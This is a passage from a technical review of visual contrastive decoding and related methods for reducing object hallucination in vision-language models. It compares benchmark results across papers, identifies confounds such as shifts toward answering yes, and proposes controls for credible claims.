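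Their numbers suggest that the contrast tends to strengthen the answer the model already prefers, although they conclude that it moves every answer by the same amount, regardless of the error. If the average shift is +1.23 over all 9,000 questions and about +3.6 over yes answers, it must be about −0.4 over no answers. We would expect this pattern if the contrast amplifies whatever the model takes from the image, but the contrast also turns many no answers into yes.

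This makes the 96.5% figure less surprising, since the questions the model answers with yes are mostly ones where the real image made "yes" more probable than the noisy image did. It also explains why visual contrastive decoding fails on these questions. The method can remove a false yes only if noise leaves "yes" at least as probable as before, which was true of fewer than one in 25. The number of false yes answers rose from 257 to about 590.

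SID's result deserves more credit than Bendre and colleagues give it. They dismiss its AUC of 0.691 partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in its shifts. But only 7% of the yes answers are false, so hallucination would explain a small share even if the signal were good. If both groups of shifts followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.691 would correspond to about 3% of the variation, and the artificial correction's 0.885 to only about 16%. SID pushed correct answers toward yes almost twice as far as false ones, so its contrast contains some information about which answers are right. The problem is that it pushes false answers toward yes too.

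They explain the lack of selectivity by arguing that the contrast pass still contains information about the object, which the subtraction then cancels. A probe could predict the object's presence from the contrast pass with an AUC of 0.940 for the misleading instruction, which leaves the image untouched, and 0.777 for the noisy image. Cancellation is therefore a less complete explanation for the noisy image.

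They also tracked the shift across layers. A probe could detect the object's presence by layer 8, while the shift peaked at layer 19 and later layers removed most of it. They acknowledge that a late shift can still be well informed. These layer-by-layer results come from one old model and one yes/no benchmark, so they don't show what happens in newer models or in long answers.

### Captions

Captions are a useful check because no shift toward yes can improve them. Bendre and colleagues generated captions of 500 MSCOCO images with three models. These are the CHAIR-S scores:

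| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. The constraint alone came close to greedy decoding on the two newer models, and adding the noisy contrast made the results 4 to 5 points worse on all three. With 500 captions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the small difference between SID and greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 could be due to chance. The agreement across models is more convincing than any single difference. But Bendre and colleagues don't report how long the captions were or how many of the real objects they mentioned, so greedy decoding might have done better partly because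 its captions were shorter or mentioned fewer objects.

At its default setting, the constraint still produces long text that is far from the greedy output. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between pairs of answers from LLaVA-1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampled answers had an average overlap of 0.34 with greedy ones. The constraint raised this to 0.41 with β at 0.1 and to 0.97 with β at 1. Removing the least probable words is evidently enough to avoid many of the errors of sampling, even when the resulting caption differs from the greedy one.

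They also replaced the contrast with random numbers. At each step, they drew adjustments from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones, kept the constraint, and sampled as before. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 51.4% with random numbers and 57.2% with the real contrast. For SID, the figures were 51.5% and 51.8%.

The noisy contrast did worse than random adjustments, so its structure seems to be harmful. Bendre and colleagues take this result as proof that the contrast carries no signal about hallucination, but if it were equivalent to random numbers, the two scores would be about the same. The random adjustments also match the real ones only loosely, because the mean and spread come from the ten leading candidates at every step, most of which probably don't name objects.

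They also argue that the contrast raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the words' probabilities. The relevant comparison is between the adjustments to hallucinated and real objects. Among the ten leading candidates, SID's average adjustment was higher for real objects on all three models, by 0.70 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.34 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 for InternVL3. With a noisy image, the difference was never more than 0.08, and on two models it favored the hallucinated objects. These averages combine words from different steps, so they are only a rough guide to which word scores highest at any one step. Still, like the yes/no results, they show some signal in SID and hardly any in the noisy contrast.

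Other caption tests give mixed results on whether visual contrastive decoding improves on greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues found that it worsened LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4%, while Huo and colleagues found an improvement, from 49.6% to 46.8%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) reports almost no change, 20.4% without it and 20.3% with it, although the time per answer rose from 3.1 to 6.5 seconds. Together, these results show no dependable benefit.

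The choice of decoding rule has a much larger effect. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025), visual contrastive decoding scored 47.4% with greedy decoding and 60.8% with nucleus sampling. If a comparison uses one rule for the method and another for the baseline, the choice of rules could determine which scores higher.

### The case for the contrast

The original paper's best evidence for visual contrastive decoding is its InstructBLIP results, which a shift toward answering yes can't explain. On MSCOCO's random split, the yes-rate fell from 48.5% to 44.8%, while accuracy rose by almost four points. On GQA's random split, both error rates fell, from 16% to 13% for missed objects and from 25% to 19% for yes answers about absent objects.

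But less random sampling would also make both kinds of error rarer. If the contrast pushed this model slightly toward no as well, false yes answers would fall with little change in recall, as on MSCOCO. A greedy baseline would help to separate these explanations, but Leng and colleagues report one only for LLaVA-1.5, and neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested InstructBLIP. With visual contrastive decoding, InstructBLIP scored lower on the random split and higher on the adversarial one than it did in the original POPE tests by Li and colleagues, but the set-ups may differ.

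The size of the gain is also uncertain. Averaged over the random splits of the three datasets, Leng and colleagues found an improvement of 3.7 points for InstructBLIP. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison, their sampling baseline was almost identical, but the improvement was only 1.3 points. The original paper's contrastive results for the 7B and 13B versions of InstructBLIP are also identical to the last digit on all three splits, including the standard deviations, so at least one set must be wrong.

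SID has better support. In *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation*, it raised accuracy on GQA from 76.3% to 79.3%. The model said yes to slightly more of the objects that were present and to 36% of the absent ones, down from 41%. A-OKVQA showed the same pattern. The ordinary baseline probably did not use direct sampling, because it outscored visual contrastive decoding on all three datasets.

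Yet Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three GQA splits, by 0.6 to 1.1 points compared with greedy decoding. One difference is that the baseline in the favorable test answered yes to 67% of the GQA questions, while LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to between 45% and 54% in the test by Yin and colleagues. Huo and colleagues reported a gain of about four points over greedy decoding on adversarial questions, while Bendre and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points across all the MSCOCO splits. SID may well help in some conditions, but nobody has established which.

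The clearest improvement over greedy decoding that doesn't come from a shift is small. It comes from the method proposed in *BTS*, which applies an image-free contrast only when a gate opens. On the adversarial split, the method corrected 21 of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers and spoiled 6. False yes answers fell from 221 to 214, and missed objects from 169 to 161. The method corrected 12 answers and spoiled 2 on the popular split, and made practically no difference on the random split. The adversarial gain is 0.6 points, and the significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. But both kinds of error fell on that split, as they should if the contrast works.

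NoLan, which also removes the image, is harder to judge because Ren and colleagues compared it with direct sampling rather than greedy decoding. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, NoLan-Plus averaged 85.0% over the nine POPE tests, while greedy decoding averaged 84.8% in tests by Yin and colleagues. For the 13B model on MSCOCO, NoLan-Plus scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than greedy decoding did in Yin and colleagues' tests. Comparisons between papers can't establish differences this small, because greedy decoding with the 13B model scored 86.7% on the random split in one paper and 90.6% in *BTS*.

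Greedy decoding is also hard to beat on newer models. *Revisit What You See* (2025) compares it with DoLa and with another contrastive method, CODE. On random POPE questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.1% with greedy decoding, 81.5% with DoLa and 84.0% with CODE. For InternVL3, the scores were 94.5%, 91.2% and 94.3%.

HALC did better when other researchers tested it on captions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* reports that it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 20.4% to 16.9%, but increased the time per answer from 3.1 to 20.1 seconds. HALC also searches for the best view of the image, so the improvement may not come from the contrast. In the same comparison, a method that edits the model's weights and uses no contrast reached 12.8% and took 3.7 seconds per answer.

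The evidence against visual contrastive decoding with a noisy image is strong for LLaVA-1.5 and, in captions, extends to two newer models. But Yin and colleagues overstate the case when they say that contrastive methods in general have no effect on hallucination. Contrasts that keep the scene or remove the image sometimes show a real signal, though their gains over greedy decoding are mostly small or disputed.

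### Controls for a credible claim

Yin and colleagues propose that researchers account for the decoding rule, check for changes in one direction, and report correct answers that a method spoils. Together with the other experiments, their proposals suggest the following controls:

1. **Use the same decoding rule with and without the contrast, and include greedy decoding.** *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, for example, repeats its POPE and CHAIR tests with greedy decoding and reports that its gains persist.

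2. **Under sampling, test the constraint alone with the same β.** A test at a lower temperature is also necessary, because subtraction can make sampling less random even when the contrast pass contains nothing useful.

3. **Report the yes-rate and the share of absent objects that get a yes.** *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) gives the gap between the yes-rate and its correct value alongside accuracy. The test questions should include some sets on which the model says yes too often and others on which it says no too often.

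4. **Compare the method with a constant shift.** Researchers should choose the constant on separate questions. If it works as well as the contrast, the second pass is unnecessary.

5. **Count the answers that the method corrects and those that it spoils.** A net gain of ten answers could mean ten corrections, or 100 corrections and 90 new errors.

6. **Replace the contrast with random adjustments of similar size.** The match should be closest for the words that name objects, since those determine the CHAIR score.

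7. **For captions, report length and the share of real objects mentioned.** Saying less can also lower the CHAIR score.

8. **Test several models, including recent ones, and give the extra computing time.** A small gain over greedy decoding may not justify a second pass for every token.

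## Where does contrastive decoding help, and where does it do harm?

An average over thousands of ordinary photographs can hide large differences between kinds of question. In theory, visual contrastive decoding should work best on conflict items. If noise hides the color of a blue banana, the model should fall back on "yellow", and subtracting its output on the noisy image should favor "blue". Questions about whether an object is present are less promising, because noise makes LLaVA-1.5 lean toward "no" and the subtraction then pushes it toward "yes". The contrast may therefore help when the model falls back on a specific wrong expectation, but mostly change how often it says "yes" when it falls back on a default answer.

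### Images that contradict expectation

The hypothesis assumes that a model shown a degraded image will give the expected answer. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* reports accuracy on ViLP after the images were resized, blurred and pixelated. Accuracy fell quickly on the items whose images conflict with the expectation. But it was only around 50% on the items whose images fit the expectation, while GPT-4o had answered 92% of those correctly with no image. Degrading the image evidently hides the evidence without reliably making the model answer from its prior. In ViLP, the question's wording sets up the expectation, so a contrast pass with no image should work better than one with a noisy image.

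In other cases, the picture itself triggers the expectation. When *CounterCount* replaced the names of subjects in its questions with general words ("parrot" became "animal"), accuracy barely changed, and models gave the usual count about as often as before. They must have recognized the parrot in the image. If noise makes the parrot unrecognizable, the contrast pass no longer contains the prior that the method is supposed to counteract. Here is an invented example with a three-legged bird and α at 1:

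| | "two" | "three" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 60% | 40% |
| Contrast pass, bird recognizable but extra leg hidden | 90% | 10% |
| Result | 20% | 80% |
| Contrast pass, bird unrecognizable | 50% | 50% |
| Result | 69% | 31% |

Mild blur would correct this answer, and heavy noise would strengthen the error. The right amount of distortion depends on the image and the question, but visual contrastive decoding uses the same amount for a whole benchmark.

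No published study seems to have tested the method on ViLP, WHOOPS! or Visual CounterFact, the color and size dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors*. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three other sets of conflict items, including CAIT, which shows reversed roles, such as a rabbit dragging a tiger. A 7B model still gave the answer that fits the usual roles on 56.8% of CAIT items with visual contrastive decoding and 54.2% with NoLan. Ling and colleagues conclude that such methods help only to a limited extent, but their table doesn't include the same model without the methods, so it can't show whether they helped or hurt. The table also includes three methods for 7B models that use no contrast, and all five methods averaged between 48.8% and 52.1%, so the choice of base model probably determined most of the score.

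*CDH-Bench* (2026), another of the three sets, defines a measure of the share of a model's errors on conflict images that match common sense. On its multiple-choice items, that share is 43% with visual contrastive decoding, according to Ling and colleagues' figures, not far above the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. For Qwen3-VL-8B without any correction, it is 82%. Most of the weaker model's errors did not come from priors overriding the image, so a method aimed at priors had little to correct. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newer model, would be a much better test.

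HallusionBench, which includes questions about both original and edited images, gives a direct comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, used it to compare visual contrastive decoding with direct sampling on LLaVA-1.5:

| | Direct sampling | Visual contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right on every version of the image | 10.8% | 14.7% |
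| Accuracy on easy items (original images) | 41.1% | 39.6% |
| Accuracy on hard items (edited images) | 38.6% | 34.7% |
| Share of errors from language | 35.0% | 30.5% |
| Share of errors from misreading the image | 42.4% | 44.9% |

The first row supports the method, because a model that ignores the image can't get a question right for both versions of the image if the answer changes. But accuracy on edited images fell, contrary to the hypothesis. The percentages are consistent with a set of 430 hard questions, so the drop amounts to 17 answers and could be due to chance.

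The last two rows are shares of all errors (the rest are mixed cases), so one share can fall simply because another rises. The total number of errors rose slightly, and the shares imply that language errors fell by roughly a tenth while misreadings rose by about as much. The decoding rule should produce this pattern, since it strengthens evidence from the image even when the model has misread it.

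The results that best support the hypothesis come from video. *MAD* tests an extended version of visual contrastive decoding on two models that process video, sound and text. On questions where a language prior conflicts with the recording, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.8% for VideoLLaMA2-AV and from 81.3% to 84.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The baseline was greedy decoding, which has no random sampling, so the gains can't come from reducing randomness. On questions where the model relies too much on what it sees, the method lowered accuracy by 0.5 and 2.0 points. The paper doesn't report how often the models answered yes, so a shift toward one answer could still account for part of the difference.

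### Different distortions for different models

Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared four contrast passes. The first used a noisy image and the second no image. The third used an image shrunk by a factor of 32 and enlarged again, which removes the detail. For the fourth, an image editor inserted whatever the question asked about, such as a car for "Is there a car in the image?" These are the accuracies on POPE's adversarial split and on MME:

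| Contrast pass | InstructBLIP, POPE | InstructBLIP, MME | LLaVA-1.5, POPE | LLaVA-1.5, MME | Qwen-VL, POPE | Qwen-VL, MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 75.2% | 68.8% | 78.8% | 70.5% | 82.2% | 72.0% |
| Noisy image | 77.9% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 74.7% |
| No image | 80.2% | 74.2% | 82.7% | 73.2% | 83.7% | 73.3% |
| Shrunken image | 80.1% | 72.4% | 81.1% | 76.5% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
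| Edited image | 82.9% | 74.7% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

Noise was not the best choice in any of the 12 combinations of model and test, including those from the two other POPE splits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found noise the weakest of four options for their own method. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, the method scored 3.15 with noise and 3.55 with the image features set to zero.

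The edited images show why the best choice varies. If the object the question asks about is absent, the editor adds it, the contrast pass answers yes, and subtracting that pass's output pushes the model toward no. If the object is already there, the edit and the subtraction both change little. This contrast can therefore remove false yes answers but can do little to recover missed objects. It suits InstructBLIP, which often says yes to absent objects. The errors of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL are mostly missed objects, and the edited images gave these models no improvement on the random split.

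Lee and colleagues also found that, with altered images, InstructBLIP tended to answer yes and LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer no. Subtracting the altered-image predictions should then push InstructBLIP toward no and LLaVA-1.5 toward yes, and the results of Leng and colleagues fit this prediction. On GQA's adversarial split, the noisy contrast raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of saying yes to absent objects from 29% to 37% and lowered InstructBLIP's from 43% to 36%. InstructBLIP's gains could therefore come from a push toward no, but not from a push toward yes.

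The ranking of the distortions in Lee and colleagues' table is more trustworthy than the size of the gains. Lee and colleagues don't make clear how the baseline chose its answers, but its 83.2% for LLaVA-1.5 on the random split almost exactly matches direct sampling in the original paper, where greedy decoding reached 87.1%. On the adversarial split, Yin and colleagues' greedy decoding beat all four contrasts. The InstructBLIP results are another reason for doubt. Without an image, the model usually answered neither yes nor no, which is a poor guide to what it expects, yet contrasting with that pass raised its accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

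The four contrasts mostly corrected different answers, so Lee and colleagues combined them, giving more weight to the passes with more uncertain predictions. This raised average accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 82.4% for the shrunken image alone, but it requires an image editor and five model runs per token.

### Attributes, counts and relations

Most tests of contrastive decoding ask about the presence of objects. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions of eight kinds, and a GPT model grades the answers from 0 to 6. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report these averages for LLaVA-1.5:

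| Kind of question | Direct sampling | Beam search | Visual contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Absent objects | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Comparison | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Counting | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Relations | 1.92 | 2.17 | 1.58 |
| Environment | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| Whole image | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Other | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| All | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.33 |

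Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and looks for the most probable reply overall. Visual contrastive decoding did better than both baselines on absent objects and worse on attributes, counting, relations and the environment. That would make sense if noise mainly reveals which objects a model expects, since an image filled with static doesn't show which of two cups is on the left. But each row is based on only 12 questions, and the two baselines differ by a full point in some rows, so no single row is reliable.

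Results from the other contrastive methods slightly strengthen two parts of the pattern. On relations, SID scored 1.08 and the method that disturbs the instruction scored 1.75, also below both baselines. All three contrastive methods raised the share of answers with hallucinations, from about 75% to between 80% and 83%. The evidence on counting is less clear because the method that disturbs the instruction scored between the baselines, although NoLan had lowered InstructBLIP's counting score on MME.

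Zhao, Wang and colleagues' method, SAFE, scored 3.55 overall and cut the hallucination rate to 44%. SAFE also runs the model a second time without visual information, but it penalizes words that the image has not made more probable instead of subtracting all the logits. There is reason to doubt this improvement. Answers were only 5% shorter with SAFE, and the number of words that clearly depended on the image rose from 42 to 50 in about 3,600. SAFE scored much like direct sampling on most HallusionBench measures and a point below beam search on POPE's adversarial split. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also warn about relying on a single GPT judge.

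They also checked whether the difference between the two passes identifies hallucinated objects. In captions of 50 photographs, it ranked a hallucinated word as less dependent on the image than another word 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. They say this beats the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which scored 38.0%. But reversing the entropy ranking gives 62%, which is higher than 58.8%. The comparison also includes words like "the", which hardly depend on any image, so it is a poor test of whether the method can tell real objects from invented ones.

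### Sound, video and medical scans

Contrastive decoding can amplify the wrong source of evidence. Suppose a video shows a silent hammer, and the question is whether the hammer can be heard. Seeing the hammer makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Contrasting with a degraded video increases that likelihood further, because "yes" is more probable with the clean video than with the degraded one.

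*MAD* reports this kind of harm on AVHBench, a benchmark for confusion between sight and sound. The extended version of visual contrastive decoding subtracts the outputs of three equally weighted passes, with degraded video, degraded audio, and both. On questions about sounds that the video falsely suggests, it lowered VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 75.7% to 66.0% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 73.0% to 70.3%. On questions about sights that the audio suggests, both models lost about 4 points.

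*MAD* proposes modality-adaptive decoding, which first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both. The model then runs on four versions of the recording for every token, and the probabilities of the three replies set the weight of each contrast. A question about color, for example, gets a strong video contrast.

The baseline was again greedy decoding. On CMM, the benchmark that includes the language-prior questions, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2-AV and from 72.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On AVHBench, it rose from 77.4% to 79.4% for VideoLLaMA2-AV and from 76.9% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Equal weights already gave VideoLLaMA2-AV 79.4% on CMM, so most of its gain there did not require the adaptive weights. The method did no harm on three general benchmarks, where VideoLLaMA2-AV gained 0.5 to 2.3 points.

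*Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correction based on the whole image is too unreliable for medical images. Its method uses a mask of the relevant anatomy to adjust the weight of image tokens, the attention and the final logits, so that the contrast favors evidence from that region. The paper reports fewer hallucinations and more accurate diagnoses on chest X-rays, CT scans, brain MRI and eye ultrasounds.

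When contrastive decoding uses a mask to mark the relevant part of the image, the results are harder to interpret, because showing the model where to look would probably help even without the contrast. A fair baseline would give the model the same region, for instance as a crop or an outline. The method also needs a source for the mask, and a mask around the wrong region would strengthen the wrong evidence.

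### Lost knowledge and lost detail

The largest measured harm is on questions that require knowledge. On MMMU, a college-level test, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 33.7% with direct sampling to 26.9%. Accuracy fell most in the subjects where the model had done best, from 49.2% to 29.2% in art and design and from 45.8% to 23.3% in the humanities and social sciences. SID and the disturbed instruction lowered overall accuracy less, to 30.4% and 30.3%.

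Some questions, such as those about a painting's style, may require only a rough look at the image but a good deal of knowledge. On these questions, contrastive decoding can penalize correct knowledge or give too much weight to details the model has misread.

Neither explanation easily accounts for a fall to what looks like guessing. With contrastive decoding, scores in all six subject areas were between 23% and 29%, and guessing would score about 25% on the four-option questions that make up most of MMMU. Chen, Yan and colleagues had measured a loss of only 1.5 points for the same method on the same benchmark, so some detail of the set-up may have added to the larger loss. The method didn't help on these questions in either test.

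Captions can lose correct details too. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' test, visual contrastive decoding lowered CHAIR-S to 51.6%, from 56.2% with beam search, while the captions stayed about 103 words long. But the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 76.4% to 70.9%. Direct sampling did worse than visual contrastive decoding on both measures, with a CHAIR-S of 58.3% and 69.8% of real objects mentioned, so whether the method loses detail depends on the baseline. The loss is clearer with M3ID, whose captions left out more real objects when Favero and colleagues made the contrast grow faster.

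Noise can also lower a token's score by accident, and the subtraction then raises that token's final score. Lee and colleagues found that, for InstructBLIP, contrasting with noisy or shrunken images overturned more right answers than contrasting with a missing or edited image. They attribute this to the similarity of the two passes, since the subtraction can penalize the right answer when the degraded image still leads to it. The plausibility constraint limits the damage for very improbable tokens, and Huo and colleagues' tests showed how much the noisy contrast depends on this constraint.

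The effect on fluency is less certain. A strong contrast should make text worse, because it penalizes predictable words that sentences need. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable. On MMHal-Bench it was 10.5 for beam search and 10.2 for SAFE, so a targeted penalty like SAFE's need not hurt fluency. It was 45.2 for OPERA, which penalizes excessive attention to a few earlier tokens. They don't give a figure for visual contrastive decoding, and SAFE's result doesn't apply to a method that changes the score of every plausible token.

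### Newer models and long reasoning

The noisy contrast still has no consistent effect on somewhat newer models. *Not Blind but Silenced* compared it with greedy decoding on LLaVA-NeXT. With the contrast, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.1% on POPE's adversarial split, but fell from 85.5% to 83.1% on the popular split and from 89.7% to 88.6% on the random split. CHAIR-S improved from 40.7% to 38.3%. The same contrast did worse than greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 in Bendre and colleagues' caption tests.

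Current models still make errors that a better contrast might correct. In *CounterCount*, two of the best open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on altered images. Across all 16 models, 77% of errors were the usual count. The models gave the usual count on about two thirds of the images with a part removed, but on only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A natural next test would be a contrast pass that hides the altered part but keeps the animal recognizable.

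Reasoning at length before answering doesn't remove the prior either. Four Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models gained an average of only 3.8 points on *CounterCount*'s altered images with thinking mode on. Long reasoning also makes the contrast harder to apply. The contrast pass receives everything the model has written so far, and after several sentences about the picture, that text contains much of what the noise was supposed to hide. If the reasoning has already stated that the bird has two legs, both passes will continue from that statement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in LLaVA-1.5's captions, where the image raised the log-probability of the chosen words by an average of 0.39 in the first half but only 0.07 in the second. The models in the contrastive tests above answered without such reasoning, so their results don't show whether the method could still correct an answer after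 it.

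## What else makes a model rely more on the image?

Contrastive decoding corrects the logits after the network has combined the image with its prior. Other remedies act earlier, by weakening parts of the network during generation, retraining the model, or having it process the image again. Like contrastive decoding, they need to beat greedy decoding without simply changing how often the model answers yes.

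### Weakening a feed-forward block

Guo and colleagues think feed-forward blocks supply the language prior, so their method, FADE, multiplies the output of one layer's block by 1 − α before the model adds it to each token's vector. They used layer 18 and an α of 0.6 for POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B. FADE needs no second pass and adds about 3% to the time per answer.

FADE's gain over greedy decoding is tiny. Averaged over nine POPE tests, F1 rose from 85.97 to 86.31, but accuracy was 86.1% with and without FADE. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so it can rise when a model answers yes more often. On GQA's adversarial split, the published scores imply that FADE raised the share of yes answers from 86% to 89% for objects that were present and from 23% to 27% for objects that were absent.

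The results also seem sensitive to the choice of layer. When Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5 and tried each layer from 14 to 22, four layers beat greedy decoding and five did worse, including layer 17, which is next to the best one. They also chose the settings on the benchmarks themselves, and the settings differ widely between benchmarks. For MME, the best α was 0.02, which raised the perception score from 1,506 to 1,519. An α of 0.5 at layer 18, close to the POPE setting, lowered it to 1,431. Someone who asks a model many kinds of questions would have no single setting that works well for all of them.

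For captions, they removed the block at layer 20 entirely. They compared the result with other methods on the same model, all using greedy decoding. PAI amplifies attention to the image tokens, and VISTA adds a precomputed visual direction to the model's internal vectors. The times are for POPE questions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | Real objects mentioned | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.8% | 80.6% | 118 ms |
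| FADE | 46.6% | 78.7% | 122 ms |
| PAI | 35.6% | 74.8% | 184 ms |
| VISTA | 19.2% | 62.6% | 459 ms |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 58.6% | 82.1% | 285 ms |

The methods that hallucinated fewer objects also left out more real ones. VISTA is the extreme case, with captions that missed over a third of the objects in the image.

FADE did little for newer models. CHAIR-S worsened from 29.2% to 31.0% on InternVL3-8B, stayed at 36.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and improved from 57.4% to 55.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B. HallusionBench is the closest of these tests to a set of conflict items because it uses edited images. On that benchmark, FADE lowered InternVL3-8B's score by 2.0 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 0.7, and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's by 0.4.

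Visual contrastive decoding did better here than in most other tests of newer models. With greedy decoding, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's average F1 on POPE from 87.7 to 88.6 and lowered its CHAIR-S from 36.6% to 32.4%. Bendre and colleagues had found visual contrastive decoding worse than greedy decoding on the same model, but they sampled from the contrasted scores. On Qwen3-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 57.4% to 26.6%, but CHAIR-I fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%, so the captions probably mentioned far fewer objects.

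### Turning down the text inside attention heads

An attention head's output is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a part from the image tokens and a part from the text tokens. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, use this split to weaken the text only where it conflicts with the image. For each new token, their method works as follows:

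1. Run the model normally and split each head's output into its two parts.
2. Use a gradient to estimate how much each part raises or lowers a score. For yes/no questions, the score is the log-odds of "yes". For captions, it is the log-probability of the word the model is about to write.
3. Find the heads whose two parts push in opposite directions, and select those in which the text part has the most influence compared with the image part.
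4. If the text raises the score and the image lowers it, multiply the text part by a number between 0 and 0.5. In the reverse case, use a number between 0.5 and 1. Leave the image part alone.
5. Run the step again with these changes and write the token.

In LLaVA-1.5, the changes apply to layers 8 to 19, mostly before the depth where Vankadaru and DuTell found that visual evidence reaches the answer position. The gradient gives only an estimate, so Cheng and colleagues checked it by switching parts off in 1,600 cases. The estimate had the right direction for both parts 87% of the time.

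Cheng and colleagues report that route gating raises LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 83.3% to 90.3% on the random split and from 79.0% to 84.4% on the adversarial split. They say that they use greedy decoding by default, but their baseline figures are identical to the ones Leng and colleagues got with direct sampling. Compared with Guo and colleagues' greedy baseline, which scored 88.5% and 85.1% on the same splits, route gating gains 1.8 points on the random split and loses 0.7 on the adversarial one.

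Some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues report can't be right. For LLaVA-1.5 on the popular split, they give an accuracy of 88.4% and an F1 of 86.5. Half of the correct answers on this test are yes, so that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 86.9, even if every error is a no to an object that is present. Two of their three results for Qwen2.5-VL are impossible for the same reason.

The caption results are stronger. CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while captions grew slightly longer and mentioned about the same share of the real objects (77.8% versus 77.3%). Three other groups measured 50% for greedy decoding on this model, so the choice of baseline can't explain a drop of this size. However, Cheng and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength of the change for each benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable.

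Whether the method works for the stated reason is less clear. Heads in which text supports a word and the image opposes it are supposed to be the main sign of hallucination. Yet when the researchers left those heads alone and weakened text only in heads with the reverse pattern, CHAIR-S was still 35.2%. Weakening text in either group gives nearly the full benefit. On yes/no questions, the rule also weakens text more when it favors "yes" than when it favors "no".

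Route gating takes 2.27 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.01 times for visual contrastive decoding, and it requires access to the model's activations and gradients. Adding visual contrastive decoding to route gating raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy by only another 0.5 points.

In principle, the method suits conflict items because it acts exactly where the image and the text disagree. But Cheng and colleagues point out that if a model's visual features already represent a pink banana as yellow, both parts of the head favor "yellow" and there is no conflict for the method to act on. They also warn that the method can suppress useful guesses when the image is unclear.

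The route gating and FADE papers both include PAI, which allows an indirect comparison. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, route gating's CHAIR-S was 5 points lower than PAI's, while FADE's was 11 points higher. Route gating is therefore probably the better of the two for captions, though it takes much more computation. The papers' POPE results differ too much to compare, since PAI scored 86.3% on the random split in one and 88.5% in the other.

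### Preference pairs that differ only in the image

Direct preference optimization compares the model being tuned with the original one. Let *r* be the log-probability that the tuned model gives an answer minus the log-probability that the original model gives it. The loss for a pair of answers is

log(1 + *e*^(−β(*r*_better − *r*_worse)))

where β sets how strongly training reacts to the gap. The loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one.

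*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of models that read microscope slides, explains why such training can fail to teach a model to look. Write an answer's log-probability as *a* + *e*, where *a* depends only on the question and the answer, and *e* is what the image adds. For a picture of a blue banana, the gap between the two answers is

[*a*(blue) − *a*(yellow)] + [*e*(blue, picture) − *e*(yellow, picture)]

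Training can widen this gap through the first bracket alone, by making "blue" a more likely answer whatever the picture shows. Chen and Li's measurements fit this explanation, since preference tuning raised the probability of good responses more without the image than with it.

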